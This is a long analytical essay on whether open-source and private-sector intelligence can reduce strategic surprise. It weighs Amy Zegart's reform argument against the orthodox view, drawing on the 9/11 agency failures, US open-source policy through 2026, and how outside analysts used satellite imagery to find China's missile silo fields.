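# Open-source and private-sector intelligence as a remedy for strategic surprise

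## Open-source intelligence and the dispute over surprise

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) consists of findings that an analyst draws from information anyone may lawfully obtain, free or for sale, to answer a specific question. The raw material can be a newspaper, a radio broadcast, a company filing, a TikTok video or a commercial satellite photograph. This material is only information until someone draws a conclusion from it, such as the judgement that a building site photographed in the Chinese desert will hold nuclear missiles.

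Governments have practised OSINT for a long time. Favere (2024), in *Debating Open Source*, dates the American effort to February 1941, when the Roosevelt administration set up a service to monitor foreign broadcasts, six years before the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was created. More recently, people outside government have also become able to do this work, sometimes on questions that only spy agencies could once answer. Some scholars argue that this work can reduce strategic surprises for governments, because intelligence agencies adapt too slowly to new threats and outsiders with satellite images and an internet connection can make up for some of that slowness. The best known of these scholars is Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, whose *I Spy a Problem* (2023) is a compact statement of her case.

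A strategic surprise is a major attack or development for which a government is unprepared despite signs that it was coming. The standard example is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Richard Betts, an American political scientist whose work is central to much of the debate, defined the term more narrowly, as an attack in which the victim fails to grasp whether, when, where or how the adversary will strike. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* quotes his definition but extends the term to events that involve no attack, such as the Iranian revolution of 1979, which ruined American strategy in the Persian Gulf. The wider sense matters because much of what analysts outside government watch, from arms build-ups to new technologies, is not an attack.

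### What counts as open

Intelligence agencies collect secrets by recruiting human sources inside foreign governments, intercepting communications, and flying their own reconnaissance satellites, whose images they classify. Open-source intelligence comes closest to matching the satellites. Zegart grants that American spy satellites carry better sensors, but some commercial satellites can now pick out manhole covers. Others detect radio emissions or see through cloud and at night, and constellations of small satellites pass over the same spot several times a day. Spies and wiretaps have no comparable commercial counterpart, and they can reveal what people say and plan in private, which satellite images cannot show.

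The boundary of open-source intelligence (OSINT) is least clear for purchased data. Favere, who spent 15 years as an open-source officer at the CIA, counts both publicly available and commercially available information as OSINT and considers the two terms well defined. She adds that few people elsewhere in the intelligence agencies know them, so meetings stall over what "open source" means.

Jeffrey Stoff, a former CIA officer whom Favere cites, argues that American law limits what intelligence agencies may collect about US persons, and that this puts large amounts of commercial data out of their reach. A private company may buy and search the same data, so on his account a dataset can be open to a company but closed to the CIA. A university team may also be unable to afford data that a bank or defence contractor buys routinely.

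These are fair reasons for reserving the word "open" for material that anyone can look up. But that definition would exclude most high-resolution satellite imagery, and with it many of the discoveries that made OSINT famous. Counting purchased data as open includes those discoveries, but it also means that much of OSINT depends on companies or governments that can grant, delay or refuse access to the data.

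### Who the outsiders are

Outside monitors are people or organizations that track states or companies without government authority or security clearance. They have little else in common. In 2021, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an academic team in California, used commercial satellite images to find new silos for intercontinental missiles in China. Bellingcat, a nonprofit that began with amateur investigators, identified the Russian agents who tried to kill the former officer Sergei Skripal in Britain.

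Hobbyists work with even less structure. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, users of the web forum Reddit tried to identify the bombers, and newspapers and broadcasters publicised two "suspects" who turned out to be innocent. Zegart includes this case alongside the successes as a warning about crowdsourced investigations.

Newsrooms did the same kind of work long before anyone called it OSINT. In the spring of 1978, the French newspaper *Le Monde* ran a series on the grave trouble facing the Shah of Iran. In a 60-page formal estimate the year before, the CIA had expected him to remain active in Iranian politics well into the 1980s. Jones (2009) compares the two in *Constructing Cassandra*, a doctoral thesis on the CIA's failures, and notes that private risk consultancies had also begun to question Iran's stability.

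The usual example among commercial firms is FireEye, a cybersecurity company that discovered in December 2020 that Russian intelligence had broken into the software supplier SolarWinds and, through it, into several US government departments. FireEye's evidence came from inside computer networks, not from public material, so a firm can be an outside monitor without doing OSINT in the strict sense. Conversely, a CIA officer who reads foreign newspapers does OSINT without being an outsider. Independent researchers, journalists and campaign groups now similarly monitor the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

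### Two schools on why surprise happens

Whether outsiders could prevent surprises depends on what causes them, which scholars have disputed for decades. The orthodox school holds that surprise cannot be eliminated, because its main causes lie in human judgment, ambiguity and politics. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, lists Betts, James Wirtz and Michael Handel among its advocates. The school's best-known text is an article by Betts (1978), *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*. Betts argued that evidence before an attack is ambiguous, that judgments about it are ambivalent, and that the reforms adopted after each disaster fade. Popular remedies also create new problems. An analyst who always assumes the worst, for example, will raise many false alarms, which can make later warnings less persuasive. In 1973, Israeli commanders thought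 an attack more likely in May than in October, when it came. Their chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, and by October he could no longer persuade his colleagues when he was right. Betts attributed the gravest errors to leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, supported this argument with cases such as Stalin, who had ample warning of the German invasion of 1941 but believed he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative.

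The reformist school, which the essay in The Forge calls "revisionist" in contrast to the orthodox school, attributes much surprise to faults in organizations and holds that reform can reduce it. Zegart is its leading figure. Her 2007 book *Spying Blind* treats the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a failure of the CIA and the FBI to adapt after the Cold War. By her count, the two agencies missed 23 chances to penetrate and possibly stop the plot. She blames their structure, culture and career incentives much more than their budgets or the mistakes of individual officers. Jones reaches a related conclusion from four surprises between 1962 and 2001. He finds that the CIA had a uniform staff, a narrow idea of reason, a drive for consensus and an overwhelming preference for secrets over openly available information. He wants to shift the burden of explanation from politicians back to the agencies.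 The CIA's preference for secrets also gives outsiders an opening, because newspapers and university teams do not have a store of secrets that would lead them to neglect open information.

Much of the dispute concerns why evidence fails to lead to action. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, separates three points of failure. Analysts may misread the threat, the organization may fail to pass a correct warning upwards, or the decision-maker may be unwilling to hear it. Zegart's work bears mostly on the first two and Betts's most heavily on the third. September 11 can support either emphasis. Zegart sees two agencies still organized for the Cold War, while Ikani points to research on an administration that had made missile defence the centrepiece of its security policy and was not receptive to warnings about terrorists. These accounts are compatible, and in Ikani's own cases warnings were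 handled well at one stage and badly at another. But the emphasis matters a great deal for the remedy. A better supply of findings helps analysts avoid misreading the threat, and may help warnings move upwards if the findings are public, but it does much less when a leader has already made up his mind.

Erik Dahl fits neither camp. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, he rejects the reformers' hope that more imagination and another reorganization will stop the next terrorist attack, but he does not think prevention is hopeless. When plots failed, he credits precise tactical warning and leaders who were receptive to it, and he finds that such warning comes mostly from local and domestic intelligence work. If he is right, people who study satellite images have little to offer against a terrorist cell, though his cases are less informative about slower dangers such as a missile programme.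 The wider dispute continues. INSS (2025), an Israeli security institute, published an exchange in which one side looks for ways to prevent strategic surprise rather than accept it as almost inevitable, and the scholar Azar Gat replies.

### The remedy as an argument

Zegart does not set out the case for outsiders as a list, but it comes apart into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence agencies adapt slowly to new threats and technologies.
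2. What governments need to know increasingly shows in open or commercial data.
3. Outsiders can turn that data into reliable findings.
4. The findings reach people who can act on them.

Therefore outsiders can offset the agencies' slowness.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The events that agencies are slow to detect might leave no public trace. If there is a trace, the people who look at it might misread it, as the Reddit users did. And a correct, public finding can change nothing, which is roughly what happened in 1978, when *Le Monde* printed the signs and the American government was still unprepared for the revolution. Jones would attribute this to the CIA's low regard for open information, while a follower of Betts would expect much the same result from a White House that had built its Gulf policy on the Shah. Either way, a collection of impressive discoveries supports the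 claims about data and about outsiders' skill, but does not show whether anyone acted on the discoveries.

The conclusion also assumes that slow agencies cause surprise. An orthodox scholar can agree that the CIA is slow and Bellingcat quick, and still expect governments to be surprised about as often as before. For that scholar, the argument depends almost entirely on the premise that findings reach people who can act, and the premise holds only if those people also believe what they read.

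The conclusion can mean that outsiders can replace intelligence agencies or, more weakly, that they supplement the agencies and check their work. The stronger claim is hard to defend because it fails if there is even one important class of questions that outsiders cannot answer. Even the writers who come closest to making it stop short. Favere describes a camp that would hand open-source work to the private sector, arguing that companies adapt faster, but this camp does not propose outsourcing spying. Stoff proposes a government-funded consortium.

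Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows the limits of open-source intelligence. Anyone could see the troops massing, yet capable analysts drew opposite conclusions from the same pictures, and French intelligence thought the likely losses would deter Moscow from trying to conquer Ukraine. Rovner (2022) wrote in *Intelligence and War* that the facts "were not self-interpreting". He thinks it likely that secret intelligence about Russian plans, which the United States shared with its allies, eventually helped to persuade the doubters. Although this is partly conjecture, because the material remains classified, the difficulty of inferring intent is real. Images show what a government has built or moved, but the decision to use it may exist only in a few people's heads.

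Zegart holds the weak reading. She does write that outsiders collect and analyse intelligence "often better and faster than governments can", which suggests a stronger view, but she also says there is "no open-source substitute" for a spy in a foreign leader's inner circle or for access to an adversary's communications. In her example, satellite images can reveal new Chinese silos but not what Chinese leaders intend to do with them. She wants responsible outsiders to take over more of the routine work so that intelligence agencies can concentrate on what only they can do. Her proposed reform is a new government agency for open sources, which would make little sense if outsiders could manage alone.

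The weak reading is easier to defend, though it can still be false. It holds only if outsiders do more good than harm, and Zegart herself describes some of the harm. When an outsider's error spreads, agencies must take time to check it and reassure the officials who saw it. Correct findings can also do harm. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Zegart suggests that public satellite images might have made him too afraid of the reaction at home to make the deal.

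## Why intelligence agencies adapt slowly, and Zegart's remedy

The best evidence that intelligence agencies adapt slowly is Zegart's study of the CIA and the FBI in the decade before September 11, 2001. For *Spying Blind*, she interviewed 75 current and former officials, all but five anonymously, and compared their accounts with the records of the official inquiries. She asked why both agencies kept working much as they had during the Cold War, even though the CIA's director had warned Congress about Osama bin Laden three years in a row and the FBI had made terrorism its top priority in 1998.

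Zegart attributes slow adaptation to structure (who is responsible for a task and who can give orders to whom), culture (what the staff take their job to be) and career incentives (which work earns a promotion). All three were visible in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which the agency set up in 1986 inside the branch that runs spies. Officers from that branch asked for extra safes to keep their files from the analysts working beside them, though everyone in the center held the same clearance. The CIA also judged analysts by the number of reports they produced, which made a slow study of a terrorist network a poor career move. When the director, George Tenet, insisted in 2001 on ten more analysts for the center, senior analysts avoided the posting and junior ones filled it.

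Many people in Washington knew about these faults, and Zegart also explains why nobody repaired them. Tenet nominally headed all thirteen American intelligence agencies but had almost no control over budgets or staff in twelve of them. In December 1998 he declared war on bin Laden in a memo that the other agencies disregarded, and on September 11 only five of the center's analysts were working on bin Laden. Presidents had little to gain from a fight with the Defense Department over a subject few voters cared about. George H. W. Bush, Clinton and George W. Bush issued 555 executive orders between them before the attacks and, by Zegart's account, used none to overhaul intelligence. The Defense Department opposed reform bills in 1992 and 1996, which had to pass through congressional committees friendly to it, and the bills failed.

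### The search for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi

Zegart's most detailed case is that of Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the men who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA watched them attend an al-Qaeda meeting in Kuala Lumpur. The agency photographed al-Mihdhar and learned his full name and passport number, and that he held a multiple-entry US visa.

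On January 8 the two men flew to Bangkok with a third, and the CIA's request for help arrived there after they had disappeared into the city. The agency organized its field offices by territory, so the Kuala Lumpur office was responsible for the men in Malaysia and the Bangkok office for the men in Thailand, but nobody was responsible for them while they travelled between the two. Five days later the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit still believed the men were under surveillance in Kuala Lumpur, and told his superiors so.

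The CIA could have put al-Mihdhar on the State Department's watchlist at once, which would have barred him from the country. It had another chance in March 2000, when it identified al-Hazmi by his full name and learned that he was already in the United States. It had a third in January 2001, when it connected both men to a planner of the bombing of the USS *Cole*, a navy destroyer. Al-Mihdhar was abroad then, so listing him might have kept him out. Zegart writes that between fifty and sixty CIA officials had access to the information, yet the agency did not list the men or notify the FBI until August 23, 2001. The agency failed to act sooner, she argues, because watchlisting had never been part of its job. It had had little reason to keep dangerous individuals out of the country during the Cold War, and it still had no formal training or settled procedure for doing so. One employee told congressional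 investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to list such people.

The FBI then had nineteen days. The analyst who requested the search was so worried that she telephoned the New York office before finishing the paperwork, which she had never done before. But she labelled the search "routine", the lowest priority, because the FBI ranked investigations of past crimes above intelligence about future ones. She, her supervisor and an FBI legal expert also wrongly believed that the rules separating criminal and intelligence investigations barred a full criminal inquiry. As FBI cases normally did, the search went to one of 56 field offices, which gave it to an agent who had just finished his first year and had never led an intelligence investigation. Experienced agents preferred criminal cases because convictions advanced their careers. On the New York bin Laden squad,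 one agent, who described himself as the squad's "leper", had handled all the intelligence about future plots for much of the previous year.

This part of the study supports Zegart's mechanism well. The analyst saw the danger and took unusual steps, but the FBI, following its ordinary habits, still treated her request as a minor task for a beginner.

The case of al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi gives less support to the argument for outside monitors. On the night of the September 11 attacks, an FBI agent submitted al-Mihdhar's name for a search of public records and had his correct San Diego address within hours. Al-Hazmi was in the telephone directory. A newsroom with access to the same records could probably have found them as quickly, but no newsroom had a reason to look, because only people inside the government knew that the two names mattered.

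### Hindsight and rival explanations

Many of the 23 missed chances Zegart counts overlap, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. Eleven belong to the CIA: losing the trail in Bangkok, three failures to watchlist, four times when CIA staff withheld information from FBI colleagues, and three analyses that failed to connect the evidence. Eight of these eleven concern the same two hijackers. Among the FBI's twelve, three events appear twice, once for how the FBI handled the case and once for its failure to connect the case to other threats. These are the search for the two hijackers, a July 2001 memo from a Phoenix agent about extremists at flight schools, and the August arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who later pleaded guilty to conspiracy in the attacks. Many of the 23 might not have occurred if the CIA had shared the two hijackers' names in the spring of 2000.

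A more common objection is that clues look obvious in hindsight, and that American agencies were intercepting several million conversations a day. In *9/11*, a reply to readers of a law blog, Zegart (2007) answers with evidence from before the attacks. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. She found that 268 produced no action and only 35 were fully carried out, and most of those were proposals to study the problem further. Some 84 percent of the recommendations concerned the same four weaknesses that the official inquiries later blamed: poor sharing of information, agencies that could not work as a team, muddled priorities and weak human intelligence.

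This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the organizational faults became visible only after the attacks, but it does not show that a competent officer would have picked out al-Mihdhar's name from everything else that arrived in January 2000. Zegart grants that no one will ever know whether the attacks could have been prevented.

Some critics accept the facts but explain them differently. Erik Dahl, in a review of *Spying Blind*, notes that the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, stressed a broader failure of imagination in American government and society. Former Clinton officials blamed leadership. They pointed out that senior officials had met constantly before the millennium celebrations, when attacks were expected and none succeeded, and that the Bush administration made no similar effort in the summer of 2001. Zegart replies that the decisive break in December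 1999 came from Diana Dean, a customs inspector who stopped a nervous driver with explosives in his car. Dean had no special warning about terrorists and credited her training and experience. White House meetings therefore did not catch the bomber, but pressure from the top may well have helped the investigation that followed, which led to suspected cells in Montreal, Boston and New York.

The study also lacks a comparison between agencies that had adapted well and agencies that had not. Zegart originally planned one but gave it up, partly because the officials and experts she asked said that no agency had adapted particularly well. She can therefore show how routines shaped particular decisions, but she has no example of a differently organized agency that caught a similar plot.

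Betts wrote shortly after the attacks that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures". Zegart answers that the American system was nowhere near the best. Both can be right, because slow adaptation can make surprises more frequent even if no reform would end them. The first premise of the case for outsiders depends only on this claim about frequency.

### What the budget figures show

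Zegart infers from intelligence budgets that something other than money is the main obstacle to adaptation. The agencies adapted poorly to terrorism during the spending cuts of the 1990s, and they are adapting poorly to new technology now that money is plentiful. By her estimate, American intelligence spending rose 49 percent, from $60.37 billion in the 2001 fiscal year to $89.8 billion in 2022, both in 2022 dollars.

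The figure for 2001 is an estimate because the government kept most of its totals secret until 2007. Zegart took the disclosed budgets for 1998 and 2007 and assumed equal yearly increases between them. But spending rose steeply after the attacks, so the true figure for 2001 was probably lower than hers and the true increase larger, which would strengthen her argument. The growth has continued. The national intelligence program, which excludes military intelligence, received $65.7 billion in 2022, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) puts the request for it at $81.9 billion. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

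Two spending totals and two disappointing outcomes are not enough to separate the effect of money from everything else that changed in twenty years. The totals do not show what each agency spent on what, and Zegart says that nobody really knows how much money matters. The cuts did real damage. Tenet told the 9/11 Commission that the intelligence agencies lost a quarter of their workforce in the 1990s and that the CIA almost stopped recruiting analysts and case officers. Zegart also says that the later spending and the new counterterrorism bodies that came with it defended the country "to great effect". By her account, money and reorganization together did help the agencies adapt to terrorism, though it was no longer the main threat by the time they had learned to counter it well.

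The comparison shows that a large budget is not enough, and two of Zegart's cases show this more clearly than the totals do. The first involved putting a name on a watchlist, which costs almost nothing. In the second, Robert Mueller, who took over the FBI a week before the attacks, had money, political support and great urgency when he set out to replace its paper files with an electronic system. In February 2005 he told Congress that the system had cost $170 million and did not work. A Justice Department review found that the FBI had never developed the management or the skills to run such a project.

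### The five mores

Zegart argues that technology has made intelligence harder in five ways, which she calls the "five mores": more threats, speed, data, customers and competitors.

The threats now include pandemics, climate change and cyberattacks as well as rival powers and terrorists. Distance gives no protection against a cyberattack, and powerful countries are especially exposed because they rely heavily on computers. Leaders also have less time to respond. Kennedy had thirteen days to consider the missiles in Cuba, while George W. Bush had less than thirteen hours on September 11 to review the intelligence on who was responsible and address the country. Leaders who act quickly may act on false information. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fabricated report of an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

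Intelligence agencies have a lot of data to handle. One soldier in the Middle East counted ten thousand classified emails that he received in 120 days. The agencies' new customers are people without security clearances, such as voters targeted by foreign propaganda and managers of banks and power companies who have to defend their own networks. The agencies' competitors are outside monitors, such as the researchers who found the Chinese silos.

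The list explains why the agencies' task has become harder, but it is weaker evidence that they are failing at it. Zegart offers nothing here like the 340 recommendations or the case files on the two hijackers. She relies on several reports, one of which she co-wrote, that found the agencies falling behind, and some of her own examples show agencies adapting. Since 2021 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, has joined other agencies in publishing technical warnings about foreign hackers. *Open Secrets*, the Foreign Affairs essay from which *I Spy a Problem* grew, opens by praising Washington for releasing detailed intelligence on Russia's plans before the invasion of Ukraine. Zegart calls this practice new and very effective, and it shows that agencies used to secrecy had learned to serve a public audience, at least in one crisis.

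The agencies also lack a good way to judge for themselves whether they adapt slowly. Weifeng Zhong, a researcher who builds a tool for predicting Chinese policy from propaganda, complains in the Washington Examiner's *Are spy agencies ready for open-source intelligence?* that they don't track which methods work. He quotes Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA official, who wrote in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had no system for assessing their successes and failures. Zhong has a competing product to promote, but he also cites a 2021 finding by congressional auditors that the Defense Department lacked metrics for tracking its open-source work. Without such records, the claim that agencies adapt slowly rests largely on the judgement of informed observers. That claim is well supported for counterterrorism in the 1990s, and plausible but much less thoroughly documented for technology today.

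### A nineteenth agency

Zegart proposes an open-source agency, which would be the nineteenth agency in the American intelligence community. She thinks open-source work languishes inside secret agencies for the same three reasons that counterterrorism did. It has no agency of its own to argue for money and staff, its host agencies value secret information above all, and other work offers better careers. In an article that Favere quotes, Zegart and Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, compare this arrangement to keeping the air force inside the army.

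The new agency would work with unclassified material, so it could hire scientists and engineers without making them wait months or years for a clearance. It could open offices in Austin, San Francisco and Seattle, where many of them live, and let them move between government and industry. It could also test commercial software and pass on whatever worked to the agencies that handle secrets. And it could deal openly with outside monitors.

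The proposal fits Zegart's diagnosis of culture and incentives, because open-source work would be the way to get promoted in an agency that did nothing else. But it fits less well with what she found about structure. The hijackers slipped through gaps between agencies and between offices, and a nineteenth agency would create another boundary. Its unclassified staff would also have trouble learning which questions mattered. In 2001 they could have found al-Mihdhar's address in a few hours, but only if somebody at the CIA had given them his name. The proposal could work only if cleared officials shared their questions with the new agency as readily as it shared its answers with them. Zegart recognizes that a new agency may seem duplicative and answers that existing agencies have had their chance, but she says little about how cleared officials would pass on their questions.

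Her theory also predicts that the agency would be very hard to create. It would need a majority in Congress and a president willing to use political capital, and agencies that stood to lose money and people would resist it. *Spying Blind* blames the same obstacles for the failures of the 1990s.

### Outsourcing or strengthening what exists

Others who agree that open-source work needs more attention would organize it differently. Some would give it to the private sector. For this view, Favere cites Jake Harrington, formerly of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, who says the work requires imagination, flexibility and tolerance of risk, and finds these missing in the agencies. Companies also often own the technology. Stoff and other former CIA officers propose a consortium that would partner with private bodies and supply the agencies with research,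 data and tools.

This design avoids the agencies' culture and hiring rules altogether, but it leaves the government dependent on suppliers. It also does not ensure that analysts who prefer secrets will read what the suppliers send. Producing findings faster will not solve the problem if the people who receive them are the cause.

The other camp would keep the work in the existing agencies and give it more money, better tools and firmer direction. Its advocates include members of a CSIS task force that Avril Haines chaired before she became director of national intelligence, and researchers at RAND, a policy institute. They argue that open sources should inform every analysis, which requires open-source specialists to sit beside the people who handle secrets. This arrangement would have suited the al-Mihdhar case best, because the person who knew the name and the person who could search public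 records would have been colleagues. But these advocates also report the resistance that Zegart describes. Emily Harding of CSIS expects analysts to be reluctant to adopt AI tools for open-source research. RAND's main remedy for the culture is repeated messages from the leadership, though Tenet's experience suggests that messages alone achieve little.

Chris Rasmussen, an officer at the government's satellite-imagery agency, goes further than Zegart and wants an open-source agency outside the intelligence community. He expects classified programs to win every contest for money within it. If he is right, Zegart's nineteenth agency would also lose money to classified programs, which is part of the problem it is meant to solve.

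Favere thinks the debate neglects practical questions. Practitioners argue about how much to sort and explain material before passing it on, how to deliver it when an analyst needs it, and whether their craft should rest on data analysis or on knowledge of languages and cultures. None of the three designs settles these questions. She calls the leadership's failure to choose a "healthy symptom of a functioning system", since nobody has explained the need clearly enough to justify the expense. Yet she ends by urging leaders to act without waiting for consensus, and warns that half measures are unlikely to change much.

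### What Washington has done since 2024

The government has so far tried to strengthen existing units. In March 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued an open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026. Favere describes its purpose as common governance across the intelligence community. The strategy also called for using artificial intelligence and machine learning.

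Congress has moved slowly. In 2025 the House intelligence committee formed an open-source subcommittee and put the first section on OSINT into its annual intelligence bill. The section's requirements included that agencies appoint senior officials to manage the work. Defense One's *Industry groups push to keep open-source measures in annual intelligence bill* (2025) reports that companies selling open-source analysis, former officials and a professional association lobbied for the section. The satellite-imagery agency wanted an exemption, and an unnamed Senate aide said that the Defense Department as a whole was opposed. The final law left the provisions out. The reasons for the opposition are unclear, but the outcome resembles the defeats of 1992 and 1996, even though the section proposed only a modest change to existing offices.

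The House committee tried again in 2026. Its new bill would make the director of national intelligence report how much money and how many staff each agency devotes to OSINT, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). This requirement suggests that Congress does not have these numbers. The bill would also require a study of how AI could help manage open-source collection, and it seeks to improve sharing between agencies. Neither year's provisions, as these two outlets describe them, would create an open-source agency.

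Meanwhile the office that issued the strategy has shrunk. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a reduction that ODNI (2025) put at over 40 percent by the end of September, saving more than $700 million a year. The published staff numbers imply a smaller cut. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports nearly 2,000 employees in February and about 1,500 by mid-August, while the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard approves plans to cut ODNI roles* (2025) reports a fall from roughly 1,800 to about 1,300, or 28 percent.

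ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the cuts announces the end of the Strategic Futures Group, which produced long-range forecasts, and of a council of outside advisers, both of which Gabbard accused of partisanship. It also directs the community's research agency towards near-term problems and away from long-term concepts. Zegart found that daily demands crowded out strategic analysis at the agencies in the 1990s, and these changes seem likely to have a similar effect. The fact sheet does not mention open-source work, but it does promise faster contracts for companies with new technologies, which is one of the changes Zegart wants.

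Jay Clayton, a former corporate lawyer, securities regulator and federal prosecutor, succeeded Gabbard as director of national intelligence in August 2026. On October 4 President Trump also named him to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials that will coordinate federal policy on AI. According to the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. The head of American intelligence will therefore lead the coordination of policy on a technology that private companies develop, and about which outsiders may know things that his agencies do not. Trump's announcement, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces, includes public interest groups among those the force will deal with, but assigns it no open-source work.

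## What outside analysts have found and what they got wrong

Nuclear weapons offer the best test of outside analysts' accuracy, because outsiders have tracked them for decades and governments sometimes confirm or contradict their findings. Zegart's Defense One article *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* counts 17 major groups or players that track illicit nuclear activity. The field includes former weapons inspectors and a coin dealer in Tennessee who maps North Korea at night. Zegart says some of their work is inaccurate but thinks much of it is original.

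### What satellites can show

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. In 2010, the best affordable images from most companies had a resolution of about one metre, enough to see an aircraft on a runway but not to tell its type. Korda, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, reports in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026) that several companies now offer 25 centimetres or better, and that others can photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres.

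Sharp images are expensive and cover little ground, so analysts often start with coarser ones, such as the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which pass over the same place every five days. When they notice a change, they buy a sharper image of that spot. Krawec (2025), in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, calls this technique tipping and cueing.

Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, so they don't work at night or through cloud or smoke. A synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud because it sends out its own pulses as the satellite moves and combines the echoes into one picture. Analysts can also compare two radar images taken from the same flight path to calculate what changed between the dates. In one of Korda's examples, this method showed that something, perhaps heavy vehicles, had disturbed roads that looked ordinary in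 the optical image. Thermal sensors record heat and might show whether a plant is running, but the commercial supply is fragile. One company's thermal satellite, HotSat-1, failed six months after launch.

An analyst also has to know what to look for. Krawec's example is a site on the coast of Fujian where China has been building two fast breeder reactors, which create more plutonium than they consume. She identifies a reactor building from its domed roof, its central position, and an older image that shows the outline of the reactor vessel during construction. It is harder to tell whether a reactor is running. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, cite possible steam in an image from October 2023 as a sign that the first reactor had started, but add that it was probably still in testing in early 2025. Krawec thinks such a reactor is unlikely to give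 off visible steam, and instead infers from water flowing out of the site that at least one reactor is operating.

### How analysts found the silo fields

The search for China's new missile silos began when Hans Kristensen, Korda's colleague, came across a short Chinese state television film of a military exercise and matched features in it to satellite images. This led him to a previously unknown missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, where China was building new types of silo. In early 2021, inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter appeared above ten more suspected silos there.

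A second cue came from the American government. In April 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that China's arsenal was undergoing a "breathtaking expansion" and mentioned missiles in silos. The Omaha World-Herald reported that his warning prompted Kristensen and Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center in California, to start separate searches. An official had publicly told them what to look for, though not where, whereas outsiders before September 11 had no way to know which two names mattered.

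Decker Eveleth, an undergraduate who worked with Lewis, found the first field in June near the desert city of Yumen. He used images from the company Planet, whose small satellites photographed the area almost daily at a resolution of three metres. The dimensions in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* suggest why this resolution was enough. A shaft six metres wide, like one at Jilantai, would be two pixels across, but a dome of roughly 4,100 square metres, used to hide a silo, would fill more than 450 pixels.

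In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth describe 120 construction sites, spaced about three kilometres apart over roughly 700 square miles. At some sites, images taken before a dome went up show a round pit. Trenches, presumably for cables, link groups of ten sites to what may be launch control centres. A high-resolution image covered only about 30 square miles, so Lewis and Eveleth think they could not have found the sites without Planet's coarser images, which cover a wider area.

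Analysts identified the sites by comparing them with Jilantai, where the same kind of shelter stood over construction, and parts of a silo were visible outside. Declassified American intelligence reports also describe large rectangular covers and camouflage nets over Chinese silos in the 1970s and 1980s.

The analysts then had to rule out other explanations. The National Interest's *Obstacle or Opportunity For U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Arms Control?* summarizes a podcast in which Eveleth argued that no civilian project would need so much infrastructure there. The federation examined another site with a similar but tighter grid, and sharper images showed that it consisted of windmills. A radar image of one Yumen dome clearly showed the airlock but little of what lay beneath the dome. The evidence improved as the builders removed the domes, more than 40 of them by the autumn of 2021. Images then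 showed apparent silo hatches on raised mounds, and access roads with wide turns that would suit missile trucks. The federation still called the silos "suspected" and warned against confirmation bias.

Analysts also used the pattern to predict what they would find elsewhere. Korda searched outward from Yumen for the same domes and found a second field near Hami on July 23. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reports only 14 domes there, but estimates from the outline of the grid that it might eventually hold about 110 silos. Kristensen and colleagues now count exactly 110. A third field, near Ordos, brought the total to 320. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, the institute that publicized it in August belongs to the US Air Force, so the credit is not entirely due to outsiders.

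Lewis and Eveleth gave their findings first to The Washington Post. *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) appeared on June 30 and included a warning that China had used decoy silos in the past. Lewis and Eveleth had dated the start of construction to after February 2021, but they soon corrected this because older images showed work from March 2020.

US Strategic Command confirmed the discovery within a month. It posted a link to The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) and commented that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along". The newspaper noted that American spy satellites had probably seen the construction months earlier, so Washington may already have known about the silos.

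### What the silos contain

The images did not show how many silos would hold missiles. Lewis leaned strongly towards the view that China planned a shell game, moving a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to target them all. The United States planned a similar scheme in the late 1970s, with 200 MX missiles and 4,600 shelters. Eveleth was neutral. Christopher Yeaw, research director at a University of Nebraska institute that Strategic Command funds, thought China would probably fill most or all of the silos.

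The images of the Yumen and Hami fields were compatible with very different warhead totals, as a calculation by the federation shows. It estimated that China's intercontinental missiles had about 185 warheads at the time, and the two fields would add 230 silos. The total would stay at 185 if every new silo were empty, rise to 415 with one warhead in each (185 + 230), and rise to 875 with three in each (185 + 3 × 230).

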